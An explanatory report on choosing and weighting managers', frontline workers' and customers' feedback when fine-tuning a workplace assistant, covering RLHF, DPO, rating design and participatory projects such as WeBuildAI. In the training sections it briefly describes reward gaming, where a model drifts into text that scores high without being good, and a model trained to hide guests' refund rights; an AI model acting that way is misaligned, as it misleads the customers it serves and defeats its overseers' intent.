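# Whose feedback counts when a model is fine-tuned for a workplace: managers, frontline workers and customers

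## How ratings change a workplace model

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment according to probabilities learned from an enormous collection of writing. A few developers build such models for general use, and many other organisations, called deployers, use them for their own tasks. Some deployers also fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on data for a particular use. In this report, "assistant" means a fine-tuned model that a deployer has put to use.

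Much of the data for fine-tuning comes from people, who in a workplace can be managers, frontline workers or customers. Managers (here including the quality reviewers who score the work) set and enforce the standards. Frontline workers do the work that the assistant helps with or takes over, and customers are the people the work is for. Members of any group can act as raters, and their judgments of the model's output are used to train or test it. The three groups often want different things, so the deployer has to decide whose judgments to collect and how much each should count.

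At a fictional support centre for a hotel-booking site, a guest asks in a chat for a refund that the booking terms do not promise. The assistant can (A) grant a goodwill credit, (B) explain the policy and decline, or (C) hand the chat to a worker. The guest would probably like A. A manager who answers for the refund budget may want B. A worker might favour C because the policy didn't foresee the guest's situation, or might dread it because they would have to deal with an angry guest. They can't settle the disagreement by looking up the right answer.

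### Why train at all

The centre would begin with a model someone else built. It can pay to use a closed model over the internet, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers, and run it on machines of its choosing. In both cases the cheap first step is to write a prompt, the instructions that accompany every request. The prompt might give the refund policy and tell the model to be polite and to hand over to a person if the guest mentions a lawyer.

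In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or piloted AI systems, and 14 of them used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Teams complained that training took a lot of effort and that they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed version. Those that did train wanted to add knowledge of their own business, save money or get faster replies.

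Prompts do have limits. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that followed them all. The rules were mechanical (word counts, required words, exact opening lines), so the test is more relevant to long rulebooks than to judgment. But a refund policy with its exceptions can easily become a long rulebook.

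Long prompts also cost money, because the model processes them again with each request. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes how the tutoring company Preply replaced a large prompted model with a very small fine-tuned one that marks grammar in lesson transcripts. The prompt shrank from 3,810 tokens (word fragments) to 375, the system became about 16 times cheaper to run, and accuracy improved.

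The evidence from customer support is more mixed. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a referral programme at the company T-Tech, starting from an open-weight model. When the assistant used the best prompt found by an automated search, a checking model flagged 58.6% of its text answers for unsupported or rule-breaking statements. Training cut the figure to 8.6%, but GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model, reached 17.5% with a prompt alone. In a live trial, GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations without a human, and the trained assistant closed 84.4%. T-Tech trained its own assistant largely because of cost and because it did not want to depend on an outside supplier.

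Deployers that depend on a vendor for fine-tuning can lose access to it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 active customers will not be able to start new training jobs either. This pushes deployers who want to fine-tune to use open-weight models, often small ones.

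Training a small model on one task can make it worse at others. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, trained a small model only to write chatbot replies. Its score on answering questions from a knowledge base, measured by word overlap with reference answers, fell from 49.0 to 18.1. A hotel centre that trains a model heavily on refund chats should therefore check how well it still does its other tasks.

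*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search among the behaviours a fixed model can already produce, and fine-tuning as a way to change which behaviours those are. It also notes that a fine-tuned model still runs with a prompt. Whoever writes that prompt, usually someone on the management side, can therefore still influence how the assistant behaves, no matter who rated its replies.

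### From old chats to a reward

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The deployer collects requests paired with good replies and adjusts the model to make those replies more likely. A support centre has years of such pairs in its chat logs. If the hotel centre's workers mostly granted credits last year, a model trained on their chats will lean towards A, even though nobody rated any replies.

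Workers' past replies can be poor training examples. Stoianov's team checked 8,680 factual claims from T-Tech workers' replies against the documents and records available to the assistant, and could not fully verify about a quarter of them. Many of those claims may well have been true, because workers could see customer records that the assistant could not. But a model trained on their replies learns to state a payment date without looking it up. When the team rewrote the replies to keep only the supported claims, an assistant trained on them addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test cases, compared with 80.4% for one trained on examples from a larger model. T-Tech kept its workers' replies only as partial references, counting the claims it could verify.

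A demonstration also leaves out the alternatives. It records that a worker chose B, but not whether A would have been nearly as good or disastrous. A preference pair includes an alternative, because it records two replies to the same request and which one the rater preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find comparing replies easier than writing a good answer. Ranking several replies at once produces pairs quickly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how raters for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that influenced much later work, ranked four to nine replies at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per request.

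From the pairs the deployer trains a reward model, a second model that reads a request and a reply and returns a single number, r, for how highly a rater would be likely to judge the reply. The Bradley-Terry formula connects those numbers to choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_a - r_b)))

If two replies have equal rewards, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change these chances. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't identify the rater, so if managers' and guests' pairs are combined, a single reward scale has to serve both groups.

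Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model to train the assistant. The assistant writes replies to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. If nothing keeps the assistant's replies close to those examples, it will eventually produce odd text that scores high without being good. It may also settle on one high-scoring answer for every request. At the hotel centre, for example, it might give every guest the same lavish apology.

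Training subtracts a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model. The penalty on a reply grows as the reply becomes more probable than it was at the start. A setting usually written β (beta) controls how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal outcome of this trade-off, in which each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. A reply that the starting model would almost never give therefore needs a very large reward to become common.

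RLHF normally starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, often on workers' chats. A higher β, the weight of the penalty for departing from that starting model, keeps the assistant closer to the habits of whoever wrote those chats and gives less influence to whoever supplied the ratings. An engineer may choose β for purely technical reasons and shift influence between these two groups of colleagues without noticing.

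Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the reward in terms of the assistant's own probabilities, compared with those of the starting model. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the deployer train the assistant directly on preference pairs. Each update makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one and gives more weight to pairs that the assistant currently ranks in the wrong order. The drift penalty remains because the starting model stays in the formula as a reference, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

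DPO saves work because the assistant need not write fresh answers during training, but as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it still needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every training prompt. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) describes a complaint-handling model trained first on 5,125 example replies and then, by DPO, on only 1,018 pairs, hand-picked to correct weaknesses the researchers had seen. With RLHF, the hotel centre could use the reward model to score A, B and C and check the order before the assistant changed at all, but DPO has no stage at which to make this check.

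### What people actually hand over

Feedback reaches the training data in several forms, and each tends to come from a particular part of the workplace.

| Form | What the deployer records | Who usually produces it | At the hotel centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete reply by a person | Frontline workers | An old chat in which a worker granted a credit |
| Edit | A draft and the corrected version | Frontline workers | A worker softens a refusal before sending it |
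| Comparison | Which of two replies a rater prefers | Frontline workers or hired raters | A worker picks C over B |
| Score | A number for a single reply | Quality reviewers and customers | A guest gives the chat two stars |
| Written rubric | A list of checks, often with weights | Managers and quality reviewers | "States the cancellation deadline correctly" |
| Implicit feedback | Behaviour that the deployer reads as a rating | Workers and customers | The guest does not write again |

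The forms of feedback overlap, since an edit also provides a preference pair in which the corrected version beats the draft. They can also conflict, even when they come from the same person, because liking a reply and being willing to send it seem to be different judgments. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 support workers at Airbnb mark which of two suggested replies they preferred and, separately, whether they adopted a suggestion. Training on clear preferences alone raised the measured helpfulness of replies from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only examples that workers had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy rose to 0.137.

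A rubric built into the reward lets a few people influence every relevant reply a model writes in training, whereas a customer's star rating concerns one conversation. T-Tech's quality assessors reviewed 674 of the assistant's answers, and the developers turned the recurring faults, such as ignoring a customer's frustration, into 14 yes-or-no checks. They built ten of these checks into the reward, along with a penalty for missing what the customer wanted. The share of outcomes that met the customer's need rose by ten percentage points, and flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%.

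Implicit feedback is plentiful but harder to interpret. *Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues, 2022) describes an Amazon system for returns and refunds that offered workers ready-made replies. Workers could accept a suggestion, search for another reply or report that none was suitable, and those actions became training data. When the screen showed four suggestions at once, workers often chose arbitrarily among similar ones. Amazon counted a contact as resolved if the customer did not return within 24 hours, a measure that would also include customers who had given up. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports customer ratings alongside self-service and return rates, which could help distinguish satisfied customers from those who gave up without complaining.

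### Where influence gets decided

People, rather than the training process, decide how much say each group has. They do so by choosing who is asked, what they are asked, how their answers are weighted, and who can overrule the result. This list adapts one in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which also distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers from those who supply evidence and those who hold some authority of their own.

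InstructGPT shows how the choice of raters and the instructions they receive can shape a model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly for their agreement with its researchers, who then wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The wording of a question can by itself change the ratings considerably. A hotel worker may well choose one reply when asked which best follows company policy and another when asked which they would want as a guest.

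Weights can be explicit, like the values between 0.1 and 0.5 that T-Tech attached to its checks. More often they arise by accident from how many pairs each group supplies. In ordinary training every pair counts the same, so a group that supplies nine pairs in ten has roughly nine-tenths of the influence. A single person's judgment can also carry a lot of weight. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller each, and contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have reversed a fair number of the recorded preferences.

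Much of the power to overrule raters lies outside the rating screen, so it is easy to miss. Airbnb's pipeline passed workers' judgments through human reviewers and an automatic filter, and the filter removed 34.5% of the examples before they could train the model that writes replies. T-Tech tested a version of its assistant trained to match workers' answer templates. It beat another version on that criterion in 74.2% of the decided comparisons, but it closed fewer conversations without a human, and the company deployed the other version. Amazon's software withheld the reply announcing a refund whenever an order was ineligible. If the hotel centre blocks credits on its cheapest rates in the same way, the assistant will choose only between B and C on those bookings, even if guests and workers prefer A.

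## Deciding which questions each group should answer

If the hotel centre shows a worker two replies and asks which is better, the worker has to guess whether "better" means closer to the refund policy, kinder to the guest or easier on the colleague who takes over the chat. Another worker may guess differently, but training treats their answers as if they were answering the same question. Coyne calls this fragmentation and finds it in the instructions for InstructGPT. Raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. Such vague instructions may partly explain why raters disagree so often.

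The deployer has to know what it wants the answer for before it can write a better question. According to Coyne, a rater can extend the designer's judgment to more cases, give evidence about something the designer doesn't know, or use their authority to decide. In a workplace, the designer is whoever sets up the training, usually engineers following managers' instructions.

### Extension, evidence and authority

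Raters who extend the designer's judgment do work the designer would do personally if there were time. The best raters for this are those most likely to answer as the designer would, and a suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?" To check quality, the designer can write an answer key for some cases and see how often each rater matches it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with its researchers. If raters disagree, the designer can treat the difference as error and take the majority answer. The designer can also overrule them, because the aim is to reproduce the designer's view.

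Raters who give evidence know something the designer does not, so it is irrational for the designer to ignore them without good reason. When the evidence concerns a plain fact, such as whether the booking system lets staff reopen a cancelled reservation, the centre should ask people who use the system a question like "Given what you know, is this statement true?" Agreement among them suggests the answer is right, since they are all trying to describe the same thing.

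Majority voting also makes sense for factual questions, within limits described by Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently. The majority will be right about 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Adding raters therefore helps only if they know the subject, and it helps less if they all learned the same mistake from the same training course.

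Evidence can also concern what a group thinks or prefers, for example whether guests find a certain apology insincere. Here the centre needs a representative sample of guests, or people who are unusually good at predicting guests' reactions. It has no reason to expect guests to agree. If 30% of them find the apology insincere, the centre needs to keep that percentage, which a majority vote would discard. Screening guests against an answer key written by managers would be even worse, because it would exclude the guests whose reactions the managers had failed to predict.

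A panel's authority depends on who its members are. If the centre lets a panel of workers decide when the assistant hands over a chat, managers have to follow the panel's answer even when they think it is mistaken. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". Its members should be a random or representative selection of the population, and the question should make clear what their answer will do, as in "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" The designer should not test members against an answer key or drop them for disagreeing. Majority rule is the usual starting point for settling the panel's disagreements, though a minority with very different needs may have a claim to extra weight. Coyne treats that as a moral question that can't be answered with statistics.

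Some combinations of these roles don't work. If the centre announces that workers will decide about handovers and then removes the workers who disagree with management, management has made the decision and can use the workers' votes as an excuse when a guest complains. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People accept a jury's verdict partly because the jurors heard the evidence and partly because of how the court selected them. Extension and evidence usually conflict, except when the designer only wants to get a fact right. A manager whose policy is "quote the correct deadline" should want raters who know the deadlines, whatever else they disagree about.

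### Where job titles mislead

Assigning the roles by job is a reasonable starting point. Managers and quality reviewers would extend company policy. Workers would give evidence about what works, such as which replies bring the guest straight back with another question, and customers would describe their own experience. Coyne argues that a company has a reputational interest in how its model talks to people, which supports letting it set the style. Coyne also argues that keeping judgment with the company makes it clear who is responsible for harm.

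But workers have a stake in the answer as well as knowledge about it. A worker may rate a handover (reply C) as worse than a refusal (reply B) because the guest would wait an hour for a colleague who can't help, or because the worker has already dealt with eleven angry guests that day. The rating is honest in either case. If the centre treats a rating given for the second reason as evidence about service, it will train the assistant to keep difficult guests away from people who could help them, but if it dismisses the rating as self-interest, it will miss a staffing problem.

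Managers' ratings can fail for a different reason. Extending a manager's judgment works only if the manager has one to extend. If a refund policy doesn't cover a guest whose airline cancelled the flight, a manager can decide what the policy should be. But a manager who has never called the hotel on a Sunday evening can only guess whether anyone will answer. An answer key can hide this problem. If the key lists a promise to get the hotel's decision within an hour as correct, a worker who rejects the promise as impossible gets a lower accuracy score.

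Customers know whether they understood a reply and how it made them feel. They are less reliable guides to what the assistant should do when its actions could harm other people. A guest who gets a credit outside the booking terms has little reason to think about the guests who paid more for a refundable rate. Another guest may want the room number of someone who is trying to avoid them, and the assistant should refuse even if that guest gives it a low rating.

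Coyne's guidance for choosing a role therefore starts with the question, not the rater's position. If the answer is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, the deployer should look for evidence from people who know. If a community's attitudes determine the answer, as with offensiveness, the deployer needs evidence about those attitudes. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no outside standard settles the matter, someone has to decide, and the choice is between extension and authority. One worker might fill all of these roles in an afternoon, provided that the screen makes clear which role each question calls for.

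### Splitting the rating of a refund reply

Coyne mainly recommends splitting a rating into separate dimensions and designing the whole process for each one, from choosing raters to combining their answers. Even a clever aggregation rule can't make up for a vague question, because the raters have already answered different versions of it. Splitting requires more rating and more computing, and at some point further splitting stops being worthwhile. However, Coyne cites research in which ratings of particular aspects worked better for training than overall ratings.

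At the hotel centre, a guest whose flight was cancelled asks for a refund, and the assistant drafts this reply: "I'm sorry about your flight. Your booking stopped being refundable on 3 May, so I can't return the payment myself. A colleague will ask the hotel to make an exception and will write to you by 6 pm today." The draft combines a refusal with a handover, and an overall score would say little about which part needs work. The centre could divide the rating like this:

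| Dimension | Who rates it | Exact question | Role | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Managers and quality reviewers | "Does our refund policy permit everything this reply offers and refuses?" | Extension | The manager responsible for the refund policy |
| Factual accuracy | Workers who can see the booking record | "Given the record, is every statement about this booking true?" | Evidence about facts | Anyone who can show that the record says otherwise |
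| Feasibility | Workers who contact hotels | "Could your shift do what this reply promises by the time it gives?" | Evidence about facts | A shift manager, but only with data on how long such requests take |
| Clarity | Guests | "After reading this, what do you expect to happen next, and when?" | Evidence about guests' understanding | Nobody; managers can change the wording and test it again |
| Tone | A representative sample of guests | "Did this reply take your problem seriously?" | Evidence about guests' views | The manager responsible for house style, who must keep the guests' answers on file |
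| Effect on workload | Workers who take handovers | "Should the assistant create this follow-up task in every case like this one?" | Evidence, or authority if the centre grants it | The operations manager, unless the centre has agreed to be bound |

The clarity question tests what guests understood from the reply, because a guest can find a message clear and still misread it. If guests wrongly answer that they will have their money back by 6 pm, the draft has failed, even if they found it pleasant. Coyne would let the company make the final decision on tone, since no fact settles whether a hotel site should sound warm or brisk. Guests' answers still matter because managers may misjudge how a brisk reply sounds to someone stranded at an airport.

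Guests are not asked whether they would like a credit, because the centre already knows that most would. Managers are not asked whether a colleague can reach the hotel by 6 pm. Both questions were left out deliberately, which should make the remaining ratings easier to interpret.

Splitting the questions also makes the argument about the three original replies much narrower. The goodwill credit (A) probably does well on tone but fails on policy compliance. The refusal (B) complies and creates no immediate work. The handover (C) leaves the refund open but may not be feasible if nobody is available. Managers and workers can now argue about whether the goodwill gained justifies an extra handover, rather than which reply is "best", and they may find that they never disagreed about the facts.

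The table doesn't show how important each row is. A small gain in tone might justify some extra work but not a false statement about a deadline, and the centre could let a failed accuracy check block a reply. Coyne leaves the weighting open, but points out that choosing the weights can also involve extension, evidence or authority. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that each group's weight may need to differ between decisions, and that the people affected should set the weights democratically. They warn that technical arguments can otherwise override what people asked for. For example, an engineer at the hotel centre could easily set the workload weight to zero because it slowed training.

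### A hearing or a binding say

Workers who answer the workload question are giving evidence if the operations manager may disregard their answer, and exercising authority if the manager must follow it. Employers will usually prefer to treat the answer as evidence, and there are good reasons to do so. The assistant speaks for the company, so if it wrongly refuses a refund, the guest needs to know who is responsible. A manager who had to follow a vote can say that the workers decided, and the workers may then take the blame for a system whose budget and technology they did not choose. A binding vote is also a poor way to establish facts such as booking deadlines, which don't depend on what most guests or staff would like.

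The case for giving frontline workers authority is strongest where more evidence would not settle the disagreement. Suppose everyone agrees that handing more chats to staff would please guests and add six difficult conversations to each shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on how burdens should be shared, and the managers who decide don't handle those conversations. Coyne notes that leaving such choices to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. Consulting workers may reduce this risk, but managers can still listen carefully and then do what they had planned.

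Rating also comes late, after the centre has decided what to automate. A worker who compares two automated refusals cannot use the comparison to tell the centre that it should not automate refusals at all. Bachmann and colleagues put the decision whether to automate a task first in their account of how organisations develop AI systems, before data collection and labelling. They also note that people who never rate anything may have legitimate views on which labels to use and whom to trust to provide them. Workers could therefore have less influence with a binding say over pairs of replies than with an advisory role when the centre decides what to automate.

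On balance, giving workers a binding say is easiest to justify on workload, because they bear the consequences and the right answer isn't a matter of fact. It would be harder to defend on refunds, where other people's money is at stake. For the same reason, customers have a weak claim to decide on credits. Customers have a better claim on questions such as whether a guest can always reach a human, although the workers who would take those chats have a claim there too.

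Coyne sets two conditions that bear on whether elected worker representatives could hold this authority. Raters must be a random or representative selection of the general population, and the designer must consent to their authority. Read literally, the first condition excludes worker representatives, because one company's workers are not the general population. But Coyne is mostly writing about models for public use, and for a decision that mainly affects the centre's staff, the relevant population is more plausibly the staff.

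On that reading, elected representatives do fairly well. Coyne includes democratic representation among the things that can give one person authority over another, and observes that nobody votes for an ordinary pool of raters. But an election doesn't guarantee that the winners resemble the workforce. Day staff might win every seat while the night shift takes most of the handovers, and workers employed through an outside contractor might have no vote. The centre could reserve seats for those groups or add members by lot. Even then, the representatives would speak for workers and not for guests. A random sample of guests, or a consumer organisation, might speak for guests. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that intermediaries such as consumer organisations could represent the public where decisions need technical knowledge.

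If managers can discard any result they dislike, they have not really consented to let workers' representatives decide. An organisation can give a body power over its own decisions, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. Before rating starts, the centre could sign an agreement that sets out which questions the representatives decide, how they break a tie and when either side may reopen a decision. Requiring managers' consent is still awkward, because it makes workers' authority depend on the permission of the people it is supposed to restrain.

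A handful of representatives could not rate thousands of replies, but they could set the standards that others apply. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses written principles and a language model applies them to individual outputs. Worker representatives could similarly set a limit on handovers per shift and leave others to check replies against it. The checkers would then be applying the representatives' judgment instead of management's.

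### What the model's developer allows

The company that built the underlying model also has preferences about whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Rules at the "root" level come first, and nobody outside OpenAI can change them. System-level rules, also from OpenAI, come second, followed by instructions from the developer (here, the hotel centre) and then from the user. Guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction, come last. If the centre tells the model never to offer a credit and a guest asks for one, the model should follow the centre's instruction.

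OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. This protects a guest less once they have paid for the room. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec in October 2026, organised around five values that start with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), compared the new version with the old and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

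This ranking has no fixed place for workers or customers. If the assistant chats directly with a guest, the guest is the user and the worker who will take over the chat has no rank. If the assistant drafts replies for a worker, the worker is the user. Under the 2025 version, a guest's email that the worker pastes in as a quotation then has no authority by default. Managers have a stronger position in both cases because they usually control the developer's instructions.

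A deployer still can't ask for everything. The root rules cover such things as illegal acts and physical harm, and OpenAI also commits to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation. Honesty has weaker protection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the October revision, describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The 2025 version of the Model Spec allowed both developers and users to give such instructions. Some of OpenAI's promises, including openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, apply only to its own consumer products, and it only encourages other companies to follow them.

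Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, states that Claude should be very helpful but avoid "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive" actions. In announcing it, Anthropic named three parties Claude should try to help: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic's detailed guidelines take priority over general helpfulness, though they should never conflict with the constitution. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of operators and users. The hotel centre would be an operator, so even its managers wouldn't have final control over how a closed model of this kind behaves.

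These documents describe how two companies want their own models to behave, so they have little effect on a centre that downloads another developer's open-weight model and trains it on its own ratings. If managers there reward replies that hide a guest's right to a refund, training will make those replies more common. The centre would have to set its own limit, for example by following the rule in its table that only the booking record can overturn an accuracy rating.

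## Involving people before rating starts

In participatory design, the people a technology affects help make the decisions that come before any rating, such as what to automate, which replies to compare and how to measure success. The centre's workers might say that guests with cancelled flights should always reach a person. They might write a third reply that suits those guests better, or ask the centre to judge the assistant by repeat complaints instead of closed chats.

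Bell (2022), in *AI and Job Quality*, collected diaries and interviews from call-centre workers in India, data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa and warehouse workers in the United States. Bell concluded that workers rarely have direct influence over how companies create or introduce workplace AI, and recommended treating them as experts on their own jobs from early in a project.

### Bargaining over computers

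Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s because labour unions wanted a say in how employers introduced computers, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu's *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024). In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and other researchers, and union members studied the systems that managers were planning for the plants where the members worked. The project produced textbooks and local action plans. It also led to agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and let them elect "data shop stewards" to deal with management about those systems.

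In DEMOS, a Swedish project of the later 1970s, researchers worked with local unions at four workplaces, including a newspaper and a locomotive repair shop. The project produced a model for negotiating over new technology. But it was far easier for a union to bargain over a system management had chosen than to offer a different one.

The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981 with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, tried to design the alternative. Newspaper page make-up workers and researchers tried out cardboard and plywood mock-ups of computer tools before anyone wrote the software. They produced specifications for page make-up and image processing, and the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested a commercial system that drew on them.

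The hotel centre's workers may have no union, and the centre may not be building its own software. The easiest part of UTOPIA to reuse there is its method of giving people something concrete to try before it becomes hard to change.

### Building a model of each person's judgment

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from grocery shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. A few employees, called dispatchers, chose where each donation went. On busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and they often chose a convenient recipient. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

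Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year with the service designing an algorithm to recommend recipients for donated food (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). The service wanted to send more food to places in greater need, but that could mean longer drives for volunteers. The researchers couldn't determine from facts alone how much extra driving was worthwhile, so they asked the people involved. They recruited three employees (everyone who oversaw the matching), eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

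Each participant first chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, 40 to 50 times. Eight factors described each recipient, including the drive from the donor, the poverty rate in its clients' neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. The researchers had drawn the factors from earlier interviews with the service's donors, volunteers and others, keeping those that people mentioned most and that had reliable data. From the choices, a program worked out how much weight the person gave to each factor:

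score = (weight 1 × travel time) + (weight 2 × poverty rate) + … and so on for the other factors

A reward model learns from preference pairs in much the same way, but here each participant had their own model, so a donor's choices never changed the weights in a volunteer's model.

In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor. In a third, they saw the model based on those rules and the model learned from their comparisons as unlabelled graphs, along with the cases where the two disagreed, and picked the one that better represented them. Of the fifteen people who got that far, ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rules. One man from a recipient organisation kept his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers to new comparisons, against 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should follow from principles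 and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices. Someone fine-tuning an assistant would normally use the learned model without asking him which he preferred.

For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a points-based vote combined the rankings. The system then showed the top twelve to a dispatcher, who would make the final choice.

The participants also set the weight of each group. All but one of those asked thought a group's weight should depend on its role. On average they gave 46% of the vote to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone put staff first because staff ran the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last because their involvement ended once the food left the building. Each group split its share evenly among its members, so one employee had about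 15% of the vote, one recipient organisation had 3% and one donor had less than 2%.

The participatory process gave nearly half the power to three employees. That may be reasonable, and at least the other groups had agreed to it. But the people who ate the food had no vote. The researchers reasoned that these clients generally knew nothing about how the service worked, and the service had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The hotel centre could easily exclude its guests in the same way, by letting the workers who talk to them all day speak on their behalf.

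### Fairer deliveries and an inconsistent staff

To see what the combined models would do, Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 5% of the donations under human dispatchers and about 20% under the algorithm. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same and 100 means one gets everything. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

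Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so the drop in inequality is weak evidence that the participants chose good weights. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice would not favour them. Still, the deliveries were simulated, so nobody had to accept or drive them. The replay accounted for opening hours and the type of food, but not for whether a pantry would have agreed to take the food that day.

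The evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews. All the participants said that the service's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust, and eight came to see the service more favourably. One volunteer still considered the algorithm fair but lost some trust in the service, because the employees' models gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. There was no comparison group, and the interviewers belonged to the team that built the system. One donor said he found it fair partly because he had come to trust the researchers, and a company's engineers may not earn the same trust.

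The employees learned that they had been following different policies. Some favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and they disagreed about how much poverty, income and access to food should count. The volunteers' models varied widely, though the employees had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. One employee wondered whether the service had simply been hearing from the people who complained.

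Another employee prioritised travel time when she compared pairs, with real deliveries in mind, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more practical. If the hotel centre only collects comparisons, it may learn how its workers act under pressure but miss the standards they would defend in a meeting. It would be worth collecting rules too and asking workers about any differences.

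Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system, but the results published since then are the same as before. *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by co-author Procaccia (2026), still reports performance on historical data. The dispatch platform that 412 Food Rescue uses now has a live ranking tool, which Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* traces to work with Lee. That account describes fixed factors such as opening hours, distance and time since the last donation, but mentions no individual models or votes. The service seems to have kept the participants' concerns without giving them continuing control over the ranking.

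### When every choice is a bad one

WeBuildAI still asked people to choose between options that others had defined. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that this is a poor substitute for a say in decisions. Their example is San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm satisfied the rankings as far as places allowed. The school district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for more diverse classrooms, but segregation got worse. In 2018 the district voted to replace the system.

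Robertson and Salehi dispute three assumptions behind such systems. The first is that people arrive with fixed preferences. The parents they interviewed formed theirs through school tours and conversations with friends, so their rankings reflected free time and social circles as well as the schools. The second is that preferences capture everything people need. A family without a car might be unable to use a good school across the city, and a council of African American parents wanted good schools in their own neighbourhoods, which a ranking of existing schools couldn't express. The third is that combining individual preferences well produces a good outcome for the group. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have stayed segregated.

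If guests miss the refund deadline because the booking page hides it, a hotel worker rating a preference pair can only pick the less bad of two refusals, and training makes that refusal more likely. Training depends only on the gap between the two replies' rewards, so a pair of terrible replies can have the same effect on the model as a pair of excellent ones.

Robertson and Salehi still think collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power, and they cite WeBuildAI for letting people state preferences about a system's settings as well as its results. They also want people to discuss which factors belong in the system. But power in a workplace is usually less equal, because managers can discipline the workers whose preferences they collect.

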